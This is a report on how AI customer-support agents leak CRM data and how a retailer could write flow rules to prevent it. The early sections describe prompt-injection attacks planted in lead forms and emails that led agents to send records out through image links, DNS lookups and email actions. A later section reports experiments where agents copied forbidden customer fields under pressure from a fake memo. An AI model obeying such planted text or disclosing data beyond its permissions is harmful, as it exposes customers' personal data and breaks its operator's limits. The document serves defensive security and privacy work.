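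PipeLeak also shows a weakness in limiting an agent to actions that both it and its user are allowed to take, because the employee who opened the lead was presumably allowed to read other leads and send email.

The retailer could have the same problem without using either product. Suppose its website has a form for cafés that want to buy in bulk, and the answers go into the CRM as notes on a new customer. If someone plants an instruction in the form, it stays in the CRM and reaches the model when the agent reads that record through the query tool. A filter that inspects only incoming email would miss it. Willison and Bista's rule requires lowering the agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text, so the host would have to know who wrote each field of each record.

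Confining the agent to one customer's record per ticket would help here. The agent would read the planted note only on a ticket about the fictitious café, and on that ticket it could not read any other customer's record. This limit would no longer protect those records if a manager asked the same agent to summarise the week's new customers, because that task puts the planted note and other customers' records into the same context.

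### When the data leaves through a link

An agent without a send tool can still disclose customer data. Many programs that display an agent's answer also load any image the answer refers to. To load the image, the program sends its address to the server that hosts it. If the agent has written customer data into that address, whoever runs the server receives the data.

In ForcedLeak, the security company Noma used the same kind of public lead form on Agentforce, again with an instruction that took effect when an employee asked the agent about the lead. The agent queried the CRM for lead information and sent it out in a request for an image (The Hacker News, 2025). Salesforce restricted which web domains its pages could contact, but one of the permitted domains had expired, and the researchers had taken control of it.

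In the demonstration, the data went to a server that Noma had set up, according to Salesforce Ben, a news site for Salesforce users. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* mentions email addresses as an example of what the agent took, and lists contact details, sales plans, internal messages and historical records as data at risk. The list of data at risk describes what the agent could reach, which is usually far more than a demonstration takes.

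Salesforce recovered the expired domain and blocked its agents from sending output to any web address not on a trusted list. This stopped the image requests but did not affect email, and the PipeLeak attack later got around the restriction through the agent's authorised email action.

A year after ForcedLeak, Zenity bypassed the list itself with SalesBleed. Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, reports that the attack again began with an instruction hidden in a lead form. The data left through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name such as a shop's web address into the numeric address of a machine. If the name being looked up contains data, the lookup can carry that data to the domain's owner. The technique evaded the control that was supposed to remove untrusted links from the agent's output.

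Zenity's researchers used their instruction to request company names and the sizes of sales deals. They pointed out that they could have requested anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. They reported the flaw in June 2026, and Salesforce completed its fix on August 18. The fix repaired the removal of untrusted links but did not narrow what the query tool can reach, which each business decides when it sets up the agent.

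Researchers call SalesBleed a "zero-click" attack because nobody has to click a malicious link or type a password into a false page. The term can mislead managers about what triggers the attack. Antipov (2026) explains in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the instruction stored in Salesforce took effect only when an employee asked the AI to process the record. Training staff to avoid suspicious links would not have helped, because asking the agent to process a lead is part of their normal work.

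Links can also leak data when an agent may email only its own user. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, discusses a Microsoft agent that could write to the user's inbox without approval. Those emails could contain images from outside websites, so opening one could send data to an attacker, possibly including download links that gave access to the user's files. If the retailer's agent may write only to Anna but may include images from any website, the email about her coffee grinder could pass her phone number to a third party when she opens it. Plain-text emails would prevent this leak.

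On December 3, 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) reported three more zero-click ways to steal data from Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Each used prompt injection through emails. The title refers to EchoLeak, an earlier Copilot flaw that Microsoft patched in June 2025.

### Whether criminals have used these flaws

One public source reports that the April 2026 flaws were used in real attacks. *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), classifies ShareLeak and PipeLeak as an incident that caused harm, on the ground that someone had exploited the flaws "in practice (not just theoretical)". An AI system generated the entry, which names no victim and carries a notice that it does not represent the OECD's official views.

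The other evidence suggests that the attacks were demonstrations rather than real thefts. VentureBeat attributes the results to Capsule's testing and its proof of concept, a trial attack that shows a flaw can be exploited. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) says the flaws "could have allowed" outsiders to take data. Capsule had a strong commercial reason to mention a real theft, because it announced its launch and $7 million of investment on the day it disclosed the flaws (Capsule Security, 2026). Yet RegTech Analyst's *Capsule Security raises $7m to secure AI agents at runtime* says the company reported discovering vulnerabilities and does not mention an attack on a customer.

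Official records are consistent with this. Microsoft registered ShareLeak as CVE-2026-21520 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) is the formal record. Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) reproduces an assessment by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency that lists exploitation as "none". A STAR Labs listing (2026) rates the maturity of any attack code as "unproven" and links to no public example.

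The American assessment is weaker evidence than it looks because it predates Capsule's publication of the method by almost three months. Arawa's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), another copy of the record, shows that the agency last updated its data on January 23, 2026. The assessment therefore cannot rule out later attempts, though Microsoft had patched the flaw by then. PipeLeak had no entry in the catalogue when Capsule disclosed it, so it had no official assessment.

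The victim of a successful theft might also not know about it. In ShareLeak and PipeLeak, the agents sent the stolen records through an authorised email action, and PipeLeak gave the employee no warning. To find such a theft, a business would have to search its logs for unusual recipients. VentureBeat's article recommends that companies with affected Copilot Studio agents do this for the period between Capsule's discovery and Microsoft's patch, but it reports no results from such searches.

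The OECD entry therefore appears to misclassify researchers' tests. The tests show that an outsider could take records from these products as the researchers had configured them. They do not show how often such attacks succeed, because researchers choose which agents to attack and seldom report how many attempts failed.

The retailer's agent reads 146,000 emails a year. As a rough calculation, if one in 10,000 carried an instruction to steal records and one in 100 of those instructions worked, the retailer could expect a successful theft about every seven years. If one email in 1,000 carried such an instruction and the success rate stayed the same, it could expect about three thefts every two years. The estimate depends heavily on the share of hostile emails and the share that succeed against a given agent, and the demonstrations don't measure either. They do show that a single theft can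 take many records. With no limit on volume, one could take all 50,000 of the retailer's records.

### Leaks with no attacker

An agent can also disclose data because it misjudges what belongs in an output or who will see it. In the largest known of these cases, AI coding agents placed more than 13,000 screenshots in public code repositories that anyone can open (Corvin, 2026, *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms*). Some of the images exposed customer records, and others showed unreleased product features.

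These agents did not use email, but they also disclosed data by combining two permissions, one to capture the screen and one to publish files. The count covers images found in public places, many of which may contain nothing confidential, so it does not show how many customers were affected. It also cannot be used to calculate a disclosure rate, because the number of screenshots that agents handled correctly is unknown. Unlike the researchers' demonstrations, however, it shows agents disclosing companies' data during real work.

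*Guarding the Agentic Conversation* (Joseph, Venkit and colleagues, 2026), an article on Salesforce's research blog, describes a test in which an assistant named Muse inserted two strangers' bank balances into a chat about fishing. A filter that looks for account data might catch such a message, but a reviewer who checked only whether the assistant had permission to chat would find nothing wrong.

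If something similar happened at the retailer, Anna might receive the right delivery date followed by a line about Ben's last order. Neither customer would have done anything unusual. The error would be hard for the retailer to notice, because Anna's ticket would close normally and Ben would not know that his data had gone to her.

An agent can also disclose customer records in response to a request that contains no trick. Tenable, a security company, built a test agent for travel bookings in Copilot Studio and gave it an action to retrieve a reservation. The action's name, "get item", suggested that it would return a single record. When the testers asked about several reservation numbers at once, the agent called the action repeatedly and put all the results into one message. They then asked for reservations 23 to 25, chosen at random, and received other customers' credit card details.

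Tenable's testers were deliberately looking for a weakness, but they planted no instruction and used no deceptive wording. The agent never checked whether the person asking was the customer named in the reservation. It disclosed the data in its chat reply, so it did not need permission to send email.

Tenable's result applies to how the retailer limits its query tool. Even if the tool returns only one record per call, an agent can make 50,000 calls, so the host has to restrict the agent to the sender's own record for the whole ticket. Otherwise, a customer who mistypes one digit of an order number could receive a stranger's address from an agent trying to help.

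### Experiments on whether agents withhold data

Controlled tests can measure how often agents fail, which incident reports cannot. *CRMArena-Pro*, an early test by Huang and colleagues at Salesforce in 2025, gave agents a simulated company's CRM, a range of sales and service tasks, and requests for confidential information that the agents should have refused. By default, the agents showed almost no awareness of confidentiality. Instructions to protect confidential data helped, but often made the agents worse at their other tasks.

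The leading agents in that test completed only about 58 percent of tasks that took a single exchange and about 35 percent of those that took several. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. The conflict between protecting data and finishing the task is still relevant, because a support agent's job is to give people information.

Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *The Claws in Plain Sight*, tested what happens when someone gives an agent a plausible reason to disclose too much. They asked models to prepare a product offer for an invented person. The context contained the person's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, none of which the model was allowed to put into its tool call. Most sessions also included a memo, written as if by an attacker, claiming that the forbidden fields were necessary.

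The memo presented the additional data as part of doing the job properly, without asking the agent to change its task or use another tool. The researchers varied this pressure over six levels. The lowest level had no memo, only empty slots for the data. At higher levels, the memo described the fields as required, then threatened a blocked product launch or a failed audit. At the highest level, a supposed compliance manager ordered the agent to ignore any rule against including the fields.

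They combined these levels with four versions of the privacy rule: no rule, an instruction to use as little data as possible, a ban on the four fields by name, and a ban on those fields for this purpose and recipient, with a statement that the rule outranked any memo. Each of five models faced each of the 24 combinations once, for 120 sessions in all. A session counted as a leak if the tool call contained an exact copy of at least one forbidden value.

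| Model | No visible rule | Use little data | Fields forbidden | Fields forbidden, rule outranks memos | All sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 18 of 24 (75.0%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 15 of 24 (62.5%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 11 of 24 (45.8%) |
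| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 5 of 24 (20.8%) |

Half of all sessions leaked customer data, and those that did revealed an average of 3.25 of the four forbidden values. Stricter wording reduced the overall leak rate from 66.7 percent with no visible rule to 26.7 percent with the strictest one. It eliminated leaks in the two DeepSeek models but had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6. A retailer that tested a careful privacy instruction on one model could therefore lose most of the benefit by switching to another.

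The table doesn't reliably show which model is safest. Each cell is based on six sessions, so one different outcome changes the rate by almost 17 percentage points. Claude Haiku 4.5's low rate also partly reflects the scoring. The researchers' program could recover a usable tool call from only 14 of the model's 24 responses, and it checked only those for forbidden values. An unusable tool call discloses nothing, but it also fails to answer the customer. Of the 14 usable responses, five leaked, or 36 percent.

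The models' accompanying text gave little warning of a leak. The two DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions without ever mentioning both a prohibition and a reason to make an exception to it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 discussed this conflict more often but still leaked more than any other model. The retailer would therefore learn little from an agent's explanations and would have to inspect the recipient and text that the agent entered in the send tool.

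Dong and colleagues also checked whether a forbidden value could influence the result without appearing in it. They changed only the invented person's income, from $75,000 to $175,000 and $275,000, and looked for a change in the category of product offered. In 60 calls, the two DeepSeek models always chose the standard category. When the rules allowed income to determine the category, the same models based the category on income in all 30 calls, so the test could have detected an influence. The result is reassuring for one kind of hidden flow, but it covers only two models and one field.

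For the retailer, the memo might be an email from someone who claims to handle lost parcels for the courier and says that, for compliance reasons, every claim must include the customer's phone number and full order history. If the agent is already working on Anna's missing coffee grinder, her record is legitimately in its context, so restricting the query tool to her record would not prevent this leak. The retailer would need a flow rule that limits what the courier may receive.

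The experiment measured what the models proposed to send. The researchers captured each tool call on their own machine and sent no data to an outside recipient, so a check between the model and the tool could still have stopped every leak. They built a simple check like this and replayed 24 calls through it. It blocked all 21 forbidden calls and allowed the three permitted ones. This confirms that the check ran as designed, but the test used few calls and only values the program was already set to look for, so it provides little evidence of how well the check would handle a paraphrase.

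The study concerns legitimate access to data, but it mostly tests pressure from an attacker. Only the 20 sessions at the lowest pressure level had no memo, and Dong and colleagues do not report a separate rate for them. Both DeepSeek models leaked in all six sessions with no visible rule, and one of those six also had no memo. Each of these models therefore copied forbidden data at least once without being pressed, because the form had room for it. A leak was easiest in that session, since the models had no way of knowing that the data was forbidden.

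The 50 percent figure cannot predict how often a support agent will leak, because it depends on the mix of memos and rules the researchers chose. With only the strictest rule, it would have been 26.7 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 14.2 to 44.4. That interval accounts only for the small number of sessions, not for other tasks, other ways of writing the memo, or the fact that most of the retailer's emails come from people asking where their parcel is.

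## Writing down which customer data may go to whom

Dong and colleagues' check blocked every forbidden call because they had specified which values it should look for. The retailer has no such list yet, and the law doesn't supply one. Data protection law is written for people to interpret, and a program cannot evaluate terms such as "necessary", "compatible" and "appropriate". Someone at the retailer has to make these judgments in advance, for each kind of email the agent sends, and record them as flow rules that a program can look up.

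Each rule needs an outcome as well as the data, the recipient and the purpose. The outcome is "allow" if the agent may send the data, "deny" if it may not, and "ask" if a member of staff must decide first.

### What the GDPR requires of an email

If the retailer sells to customers in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to it as a controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Most of what goes into a flow rule comes from Article 5. Purpose limitation, in Article 5(1)(b), requires the retailer to collect data only for specified purposes. "Customer service" is too broad to check an email against, so the retailer needs narrower purposes, such as answering a delivery question or tracing a lost parcel. Minimisation, in Article 5(1)(c), limits the data to the fields each purpose needs. Article 5(1)(f) requires protection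 against unauthorised processing, which includes sending data to the wrong person. Under Article 5(2), the retailer must also be able to show that it complies, and a dated table of flow rules would help it do so.

When a controller wants to use customer data for a new purpose, Article 6(4) requires it to consider whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, unless the customer consents or a specific law provides for the new use. The controller must consider the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, how sensitive the data is, the possible consequences for the person, and safeguards such as encryption.

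Suppose Anna reports that her coffee grinder has broken, and the retailer wants to send her name and address to the manufacturer's repair centre. The repair follows from the sale, Anna would expect it, the data is ordinary and the repair benefits her, so the new use is probably compatible. Sending the same two fields to an insurance broker has little connection with the sale and could bring her unwanted calls. Article 6(4) does not assign weights to these factors, so a program cannot calculate the answer. A person can consider them once for each type of recipient, then record "allow" for repair centres and "deny" for brokers.

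Article 25 requires the controller to build data protection into the system's design and, by default, to process only the data that each purpose needs. This limit applies to the amount of data, what the controller does with it, how long the controller keeps it and who can reach it. The retailer should therefore deny any flow that no rule allows. Launching the agent with an unrestricted send tool and adding a prohibition after each complaint would reverse that default.

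If the language model runs on another company's servers, Anna's record leaves the retailer before the agent writes to her. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, treats an outside service that receives personal data to do part of the controller's work as a processor. Article 28 requires a contract that binds a processor to the controller's documented instructions. The AEPD also warns that a provider might reuse the data for its own purposes, such as retraining a model, and says that the controller must tell customers about any new recipients that result from introducing an agent. The retailer's list of data flows should therefore include the model provider, even though the agent doesn't email it.

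Article 29 forbids a processor, or anyone working under the controller's authority, to process personal data except on the controller's instructions or where the law requires it. An agent is not a legal person, so the article binds the retailer's staff and suppliers rather than the agent. The retailer can still use this standard for prompt injection, because a line hidden in a complaint about a toaster is not an instruction from the controller. The agent may act on Anna's request for her invoice only because the retailer has decided that it should fulfil such requests.

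Article 32 of the GDPR requires security appropriate to the risk, taking account of cost and the current state of technology, and lists unauthorised disclosure among the risks to consider. In a 2023 case about a hacked Bulgarian tax agency, the EU's Court of Justice held that a leak does not by itself prove that a controller's measures were inadequate, but that the controller must prove they were appropriate. A retailer would struggle to prove this if it gave its agent an unrestricted send tool after researchers had repeatedly published attacks on this design.

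Vendors sometimes overstate the penalties. *When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) cites fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of global annual revenue for an agent that breaches GDPR Articles 5(1)(f) and 32. That maximum applies to Article 5, but the maximum for breaching Article 32 alone is €10 million or 2 percent. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for controlling agents' access.

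### Whether the EU has changed these duties

The provisions above still applied in late October 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, which the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws. The Council, which represents the member states, agreed on its negotiating position on October 21, 2026. The European Parliament had not yet agreed on its own, and talks on a final text could not start until it did, as White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

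The Commission's proposal would not change Articles 25, 28, 29 or 32. Its one change to purpose limitation would treat further use for archiving, research or statistics as compatible without the Article 6(4) test, but the support agent's emails serve none of those purposes.

The Council of the EU's June draft position, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would amend fourteen GDPR articles and add one on pseudonymisation, which means replacing names and other identifiers with codes. According to White, the Council rejected the Commission's narrower definition of personal data, which might have exempted some coded records from the law. The retailer would have gained little from that definition, because an email to Anna's address about her parcel identifies her under either version. The retailer can base its rules on the current law and review them when the EU adopts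 a final text.

### What two regulators have published about agents

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on AI agents in January 2026. Inside Privacy notes that the ICO does not present it as guidance, so it indicates how the regulator thinks but creates no new duties. The UK's version of the GDPR has the same wording on data minimisation as the EU's.

In its chapter *Data protection and privacy risks*, the ICO says that an organisation remains responsible for how it uses personal data, even if it cannot fully control its agent's behaviour, because it chose to deploy the agent and accept the risk. A business therefore cannot blame its agent for an error. The ICO expects businesses to be tempted to define purposes broadly enough to cover anything an agent might do, and asks them instead to specify a purpose at each stage of processing.

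The ICO rules out giving an agent information "just because it might be useful in the future". Some of the companies it consulted wanted to start with narrow access and widen it as the agent proved reliable, while others argued that agents work better with more context from the start. The ICO did not dismiss the second view, but it concluded that lawful agents will depend on tools to manage access, and it compared this to least privilege. Its examples of poor implementation include systems with no clear purpose, connections to databases the task does not need, and, as with the retailer's agent, no measures to control the further sharing of information.

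EU law restricts decisions made solely by automated means when they have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Most support emails have no such effect. But the AEPD warns in its document that letting an agent send information by email can still endanger confidentiality, so the controller has to include this use of email in its risk assessment.

It recommends a minimum standard called the Rule of 2, which the Chromium browser project used in 2021 and others later adapted to agents. An agent may combine at most two of these properties without further safeguards:

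- It processes input that nobody has checked.
- It can reach sensitive information.
- It acts automatically.

The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email. It says nobody should allow such an agent to accept messages that might contain an attack, have unrestricted access to sensitive information and send replies by itself, all at the same time. The retailer's agent is configured this way.

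The retailer could remove any one of the three: automatic action, access to personal data, or unchecked input. Without automatic action, staff would have to approve about 400 emails a day. Without access to personal data, the agent could not tell customers where their parcels are. To remove unchecked input, the retailer would have to replace email, at least for common questions, with a page where logged-in customers pick an order and a question from a menu. The agent would also have to ignore the free text in staff notes and web forms.

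It is less clear whether the retailer would satisfy the rule by limiting the agent to one customer's record per ticket. The AEPD's example refers to access "without restriction", but when an agent reads unchecked input and acts automatically, the AEPD's remedy is to block sensitive information or personal data altogether, so on a strict reading even one record is too much. The AEPD describes the rule as a starting point based on cybersecurity, and the controller must still consider minimisation and the other duties.

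The AEPD's other advice is easier to turn into flow rules. It wants controllers to document the data flows, including each outside party and its legal role, and to define which data sources an agent may reach for each purpose. It also applies minimisation to individual steps. A tool that corrects the grammar of an email doesn't need the recipient's name, while a tool that sends the email needs the name but doesn't need to analyse the content. Similarly, someone checking whether an employee is on an event's guest list can ask the organiser about that one person without exposing the other guests. The retailer's query tool could likewise return a delivery day instead of Anna's whole record.

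### How American law handles necessity

The US has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but two of its laws contain a similar limit on the amount of data. The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) covers healthcare providers, health insurers and companies that handle data for them. Under its "minimum necessary" rule, they must make reasonable efforts to limit health information to what the purpose requires.

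HIPAA's regulations show how to put such a rule into practice, although they do not apply to a shop that sells coffee grinders. The organisation identifies which groups of staff need which categories of information. For routine disclosures, it may adopt a standard protocol that limits what goes out. For all others, it must set criteria and review each request individually. A flow-rule table can follow the same division, with "allow" for routine emails and "ask" for unusual ones.

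The minimum necessary rule does not cover disclosures to the patient or to a provider treating the patient. The GDPR has no matching exemption, so minimisation applies even when the retailer writes to Anna about her own order.

The California Consumer Privacy Act requires a business's use and sharing of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose for which the business collected it, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context of collection. Under the state's regulations, this depends on what the consumer would reasonably expect, the minimum data the purpose needs, the harm that might follow and the safeguards in place. In one of the regulations' examples, which is close to the retailer's case, a shop may need the order, payment and shipping details and the customer's email address to complete an online purchase and email a confirmation.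 An agent that added Anna's purchase history to the confirmation would go beyond that list.

California also lets consumers sue after certain data breaches. Kolhe cites damages of $100 to $750 per consumer per incident, or $5 million to $37.5 million for 50,000 customers. Consumers can sue only over specified kinds of data, such as medical information or an email address together with its password. A leak of delivery addresses and orders would not normally qualify.

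### The NIST controls

A security team may find it easier to start from technical standards than from statutes. Special Publication 800-53, from the US standards agency NIST, is a catalogue of security and privacy controls. Federal agencies must use it, and many businesses use it voluntarily. Three of its access controls are relevant to the retailer's agent.

AC-4, information flow enforcement, requires a system to control where information travels, both within the system and between connected systems. NIST contrasts this with controlling who may access the information, the distinction Denning drew in 1976. AC-4 leaves a blank for the organisation's own flow policy, so a business that buys a filtering product but never writes the policy has not met the control. The retailer's table of flow rules would fill the blank.

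AC-5, separation of duties, requires the organisation to identify which duties different people should perform and set access rights to match. For the retailer, this applies to the flow rules. The developer who maintains the agent should not be able to change a "deny" to an "allow" without someone else's approval, and the agent should have no access to the table. The data that the rules depend on needs similar protection. If the retailer later let the agent update customer records, an attacker could ask it to change Anna's registered email address and then request her invoice. Both steps would follow the rules, so a different process should handle changes of address.

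AC-6, least privilege, covers processes acting on behalf of users as well as users, so it applies to the agent's account. None of these three controls covers the purpose of a flow. NIST covers purpose in a separate family on personal information, where control PT-3 requires an organisation to document its purposes for processing data and restrict processing to them. An optional addition to PT-3 attaches the permitted purposes to the data as tags, similar to the labels in Denning's model.

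NIST has not finished adapting the catalogue to agents. In August 2025, it proposed overlays, which are versions of the controls tailored to particular uses. They include one for single-agent systems and one for multi-agent systems.

### Checking the recipient as well as the requester

Most access systems check whether the person making a request may see the data. This was usually enough when an application showed its results to that person, but an agent's output can reach other people. Kolhe retells a scenario from a white paper by the OpenID Foundation, a standards body. A chief financial officer adds an agent to a group chat, where it works with the officer's access rights. When a junior analyst asks about the quarterly compensation budget, the agent opens the salary files, which the officer may read, and posts an answer that reveals the chief executive's pay to everyone in the chat.

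Kolhe proposes working out who will see the answer before the agent retrieves anything, then letting it fetch only data that all of them may see. This is the intersection of the recipients' permissions, so adding a recipient can shrink the set but not enlarge it. Suppose that, for a delivery problem, Anna may receive her name, address, phone number, tracking number and invoice, and the courier may receive only the first four. An email to both may then contain only those four.

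With a flow-rule table, a program can do the same by looking up each class of data for each recipient and applying the strictest result. An email with three classes of data and two recipients needs six lookups, and a single "deny" stops it. The program has to count everyone in the copy and blind copy fields, and every member of any mailing list, as a recipient.

Some recipients are machines. Kolhe describes a case in which the chat service Slack fetched a link in an agent's message to show a preview, and the link leaked data in the same way as the image address in ForcedLeak.

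Kolhe presents four flaws from 2025 as failures to check recipients, but only three fit. In the fourth, software from ServiceNow failed to check the requester, so an attacker who knew an employee's email address could impersonate that employee. The retailer needs both checks, because Anna's data could reach a stranger who pretends to be her or one whom the agent adds to the email.

The retailer can reduce the first risk by having the agent send its answer to the email address stored in Anna's record, not to a reply address given in the incoming message. If someone forges Anna's address in the "From" line, Anna then receives her own delivery date, which does little harm. If she writes from a new address, a member of staff has to confirm the change before the agent uses it.

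Using an intersection of permissions also does not remove the need to check the purpose of sharing the data. A support supervisor may be entitled to open any customer's record, but that does not justify emailing her Anna's purchase history when the question is about a late parcel.

### A table for the retailer

The table below gives the retailer a first version. "Registered address" means the email address in the customer's record.

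| Data | Recipient | Purpose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier, tracking number, delivery day | Customer, at the registered address | Answer a delivery question | Allow |
| Invoice | Customer, at the registered address | Supply a copy on request | Allow |
| Order history, staff notes | Customer, at the registered address | Answer a delivery question | Deny |
| All data held about the customer | Customer, after an identity check | Answer a formal request for her own data | Ask |
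| Name, delivery address, phone number, tracking number | Courier, at the address in its contract | Trace a parcel | Allow |
| Description and value of the goods | Courier, at the address in its contract | Claim for a lost parcel | Ask |
| Order history, staff notes | Courier | Any | Deny |
| Delivery day | Customer's spouse | Answer a question about the customer's order | Ask |
| Ticket number and link to the record | Support supervisor | Escalate a complaint | Allow |
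| Copy of the record | Any internal mailbox | Escalate a complaint | Deny |
| Health details from a customer's message | Product safety officer | Investigate an injury | Ask |
| Name, email address, past purchases | Customer | Marketing | Deny |
| Anything else | Anyone | Any | Deny |

Whether Anna may receive staff notes depends on the purpose. An answer about a parcel should not include them, but Article 15 of the GDPR gives her the right to a copy of her personal data, which can include what staff have written about her. Data minimisation is not a reason to refuse such a request. A trained employee should handle the request, since the notes may also contain information about other people.

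The agent should not choose the purpose freely. If it could label any email "trace a parcel", a planted instruction could make it apply that label wrongly. The retailer could instead have the host set the purpose from the form the customer used, or from a short list of ticket types that staff can audit. Some tickets will still be miscategorised, but the agent can then send only what the assigned category permits. The software that enforces the table also has to recognise each class of data, which is simple for a phone number in its own field and much harder when an email paraphrases the data.

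### Four difficult rows

**The courier.** The courier needs Anna's address and often her phone number. Anyone can pose as the courier's claims department, so the rule has to name the email address in the contract and ignore any address given in a message. The retailer also has to establish whether the courier is a controller or a processor. The AEPD notes that two companies can each be a controller when one passes personal data to the other, as when a clinic sends treatment costs to an insurer. If the courier decides how to use the addresses it receives, it is likely to be a controller too, and a contract written for a processor would not fit.

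A claim for a lost parcel may require a description of the goods, which can reveal more than an address. The courier might learn something about Anna's health from a blood pressure monitor, though it would learn little about her from a coffee grinder. In the table, this row is therefore marked for referral to a person. The retailer could later split the row by product type and let the agent share descriptions of harmless products.

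**A spouse asking about an order.** Suppose Anna's husband writes from his own address to ask when her grinder will arrive. The GDPR gives spouses no special right to each other's data, and the retailer cannot tell from an email whether the two are still together. Even a refusal such as "We can't discuss Anna's order with you" confirms that Anna has placed an order. The agent should therefore give the same neutral reply to anyone whose address matches no relevant record, whether or not the order exists.

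A member of staff can then decide whether to email Anna for permission. This takes judgment, because the message would tell Anna that her husband has been asking, which might spoil a birthday present or alarm her if she has left him. If she agrees, the retailer can record a temporary rule that allows this delivery day to be sent to his email address until the parcel arrives. If the husband placed the order himself and had it sent to Anna, he is the customer, and the first row of the table applies to him.

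**An internal escalation.** Anna becomes angry, and the agent passes her complaint to a supervisor. An address such as escalations@ can deliver to a dozen people, including temporary workers and outside contractors, though staff may regard an internal email as harmless. The AEPD asks controllers to apply the need-to-know principle to agents, and being on a mailing list does not establish a need to know.

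The retailer can avoid most of the problem by sending a ticket number and a link. When the supervisor opens the record, the CRM checks her permissions and logs the access. If she later leaves the company, the link will no longer open the record for her. A copied record would stay in every recipient's mailbox, where the retailer could not easily correct or delete it.

If Anna writes that the grinder cut her hand and that she takes blood thinners, her message also contains health data, which Article 9 of the GDPR protects more strictly than other personal data. Health data has its own row in the table because the product safety officer may need it and the rest of the support team does not.

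Anna's record shows that she bought a grinder, so the agent could send her a marketing email suggesting coffee beans. The EU's ePrivacy Directive generally requires consent before a business sends marketing by email. A business doesn't need consent if it obtained the address through a sale, advertises its own similar products, and lets the customer refuse both when it collects the address and in every message. Under Article 21 of the GDPR, Anna may also object to direct marketing at any time, and the retailer must then stop.

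A program can check whether Anna has bought something and whether she has objected, but it cannot easily determine whether beans are "similar" to a grinder. The support agent does not need to decide this, so the table bars it from sending any marketing and leaves campaigns to a separate system that holds the record of consents and objections.

An agent can break advertising rules by ending an ordinary reply with a friendly promotional line. In 2015, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against an insurer whose automatic replies advertised a weather warning service to a customer who had objected to advertising. The advertising was unlawful even though the replies also confirmed receipt of his messages. US law is more lenient because it classifies a mixed message by its primary purpose, so a delivery notice with a short advertisement at the end may still count as a service message. A retailer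 that serves both markets can follow the stricter rule by instructing its agent to leave offers out of service replies.

### Judgments that don't fit into rules

A program can check whether a recipient is on a list, but it cannot decide who belongs there. Nor can it apply the Article 6(4) test or decide what is "necessary". For example, whether a courier needs Anna's phone number depends on how its drivers work, and may change when the retailer switches courier. Each rule should therefore have an owner, a recorded reason and a review date.

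The GDPR allows some uses of data on the basis of a legitimate interest, which the controller must weigh against the interests of the person concerned. For example, the retailer might want to tell a payment company about a customer who repeatedly claims that parcels never arrived. The retailer has an interest in preventing fraud, but the customer may be honest and live in a building where thieves take parcels. Software could easily count the claims, but the count isn't enough to decide whether the disclosure is fair, so the disclosure belongs under "ask".

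Inferences, such as the agent's conclusion that Anna has left her partner, are even harder to write rules for because they match no field in the table. The ICO advises organisations to assess whether an agent could infer special category data, such as health or religion, even when its purpose does not involve such data. The retailer can reduce this risk by limiting replies to the fields the purpose needs, but it cannot list every conclusion someone might draw from those fields.

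A correct rule can also produce the wrong result. Suppose Anna's registered email address is still an account she once shared with her former partner. An email containing her new delivery address would pass every check in the table and give her former partner an address she wants to keep private. The only warning in the CRM might be a staff note asking colleagues to phone her instead. The retailer could turn such notes into a "do not email" field that a program can check before every message. Someone would still have to read the old notes and decide which customers to mark.

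## Listing the agent's permissions and narrowing each one

The retailer can put much of its flow-rule table into effect before the agent reads its first email, using settings that limit which records the query tool returns, where the send tool delivers and how long each tool stays available. Because the retailer chooses these settings in advance, they can't respond to what the agent has read on a particular ticket, but an attacker also can't change them by manipulating the agent.

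### The inventory

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) distinguishes an agent's reachable surface from its effective blast radius. The reachable surface is all the data, systems, actions and destinations the agent can get to. The blast radius is the harm that remains possible after the controls have done their work. An inventory records the reachable surface. For the retailer's agent, it might start like this:

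| Question | Obvious answers | Answers that are easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| What can the agent read? | Customer records, delivery status | Staff notes, attachments, earlier emails in the thread, anything it remembers from other tickets |
| Who can put text in front of it? | Anyone who knows the support address | People who fill in the wholesale form, staff who paste a customer's words into a note, the courier, whoever wrote the tool descriptions |
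| How can data leave? | The text of an email | The subject line, attachments, links, images, other agents it can message, the model provider's servers, logs |

An administrator can export the agent's permissions from the CRM and the mail system, but the export won't show whether the agent is exposed to untrusted text. *When Safe Skills Collide* (2026), which lists ten dangerous combinations of agent capabilities, treats that exposure as part of how an attack arrives. To find it, someone has to check who can write in each field the agent reads.

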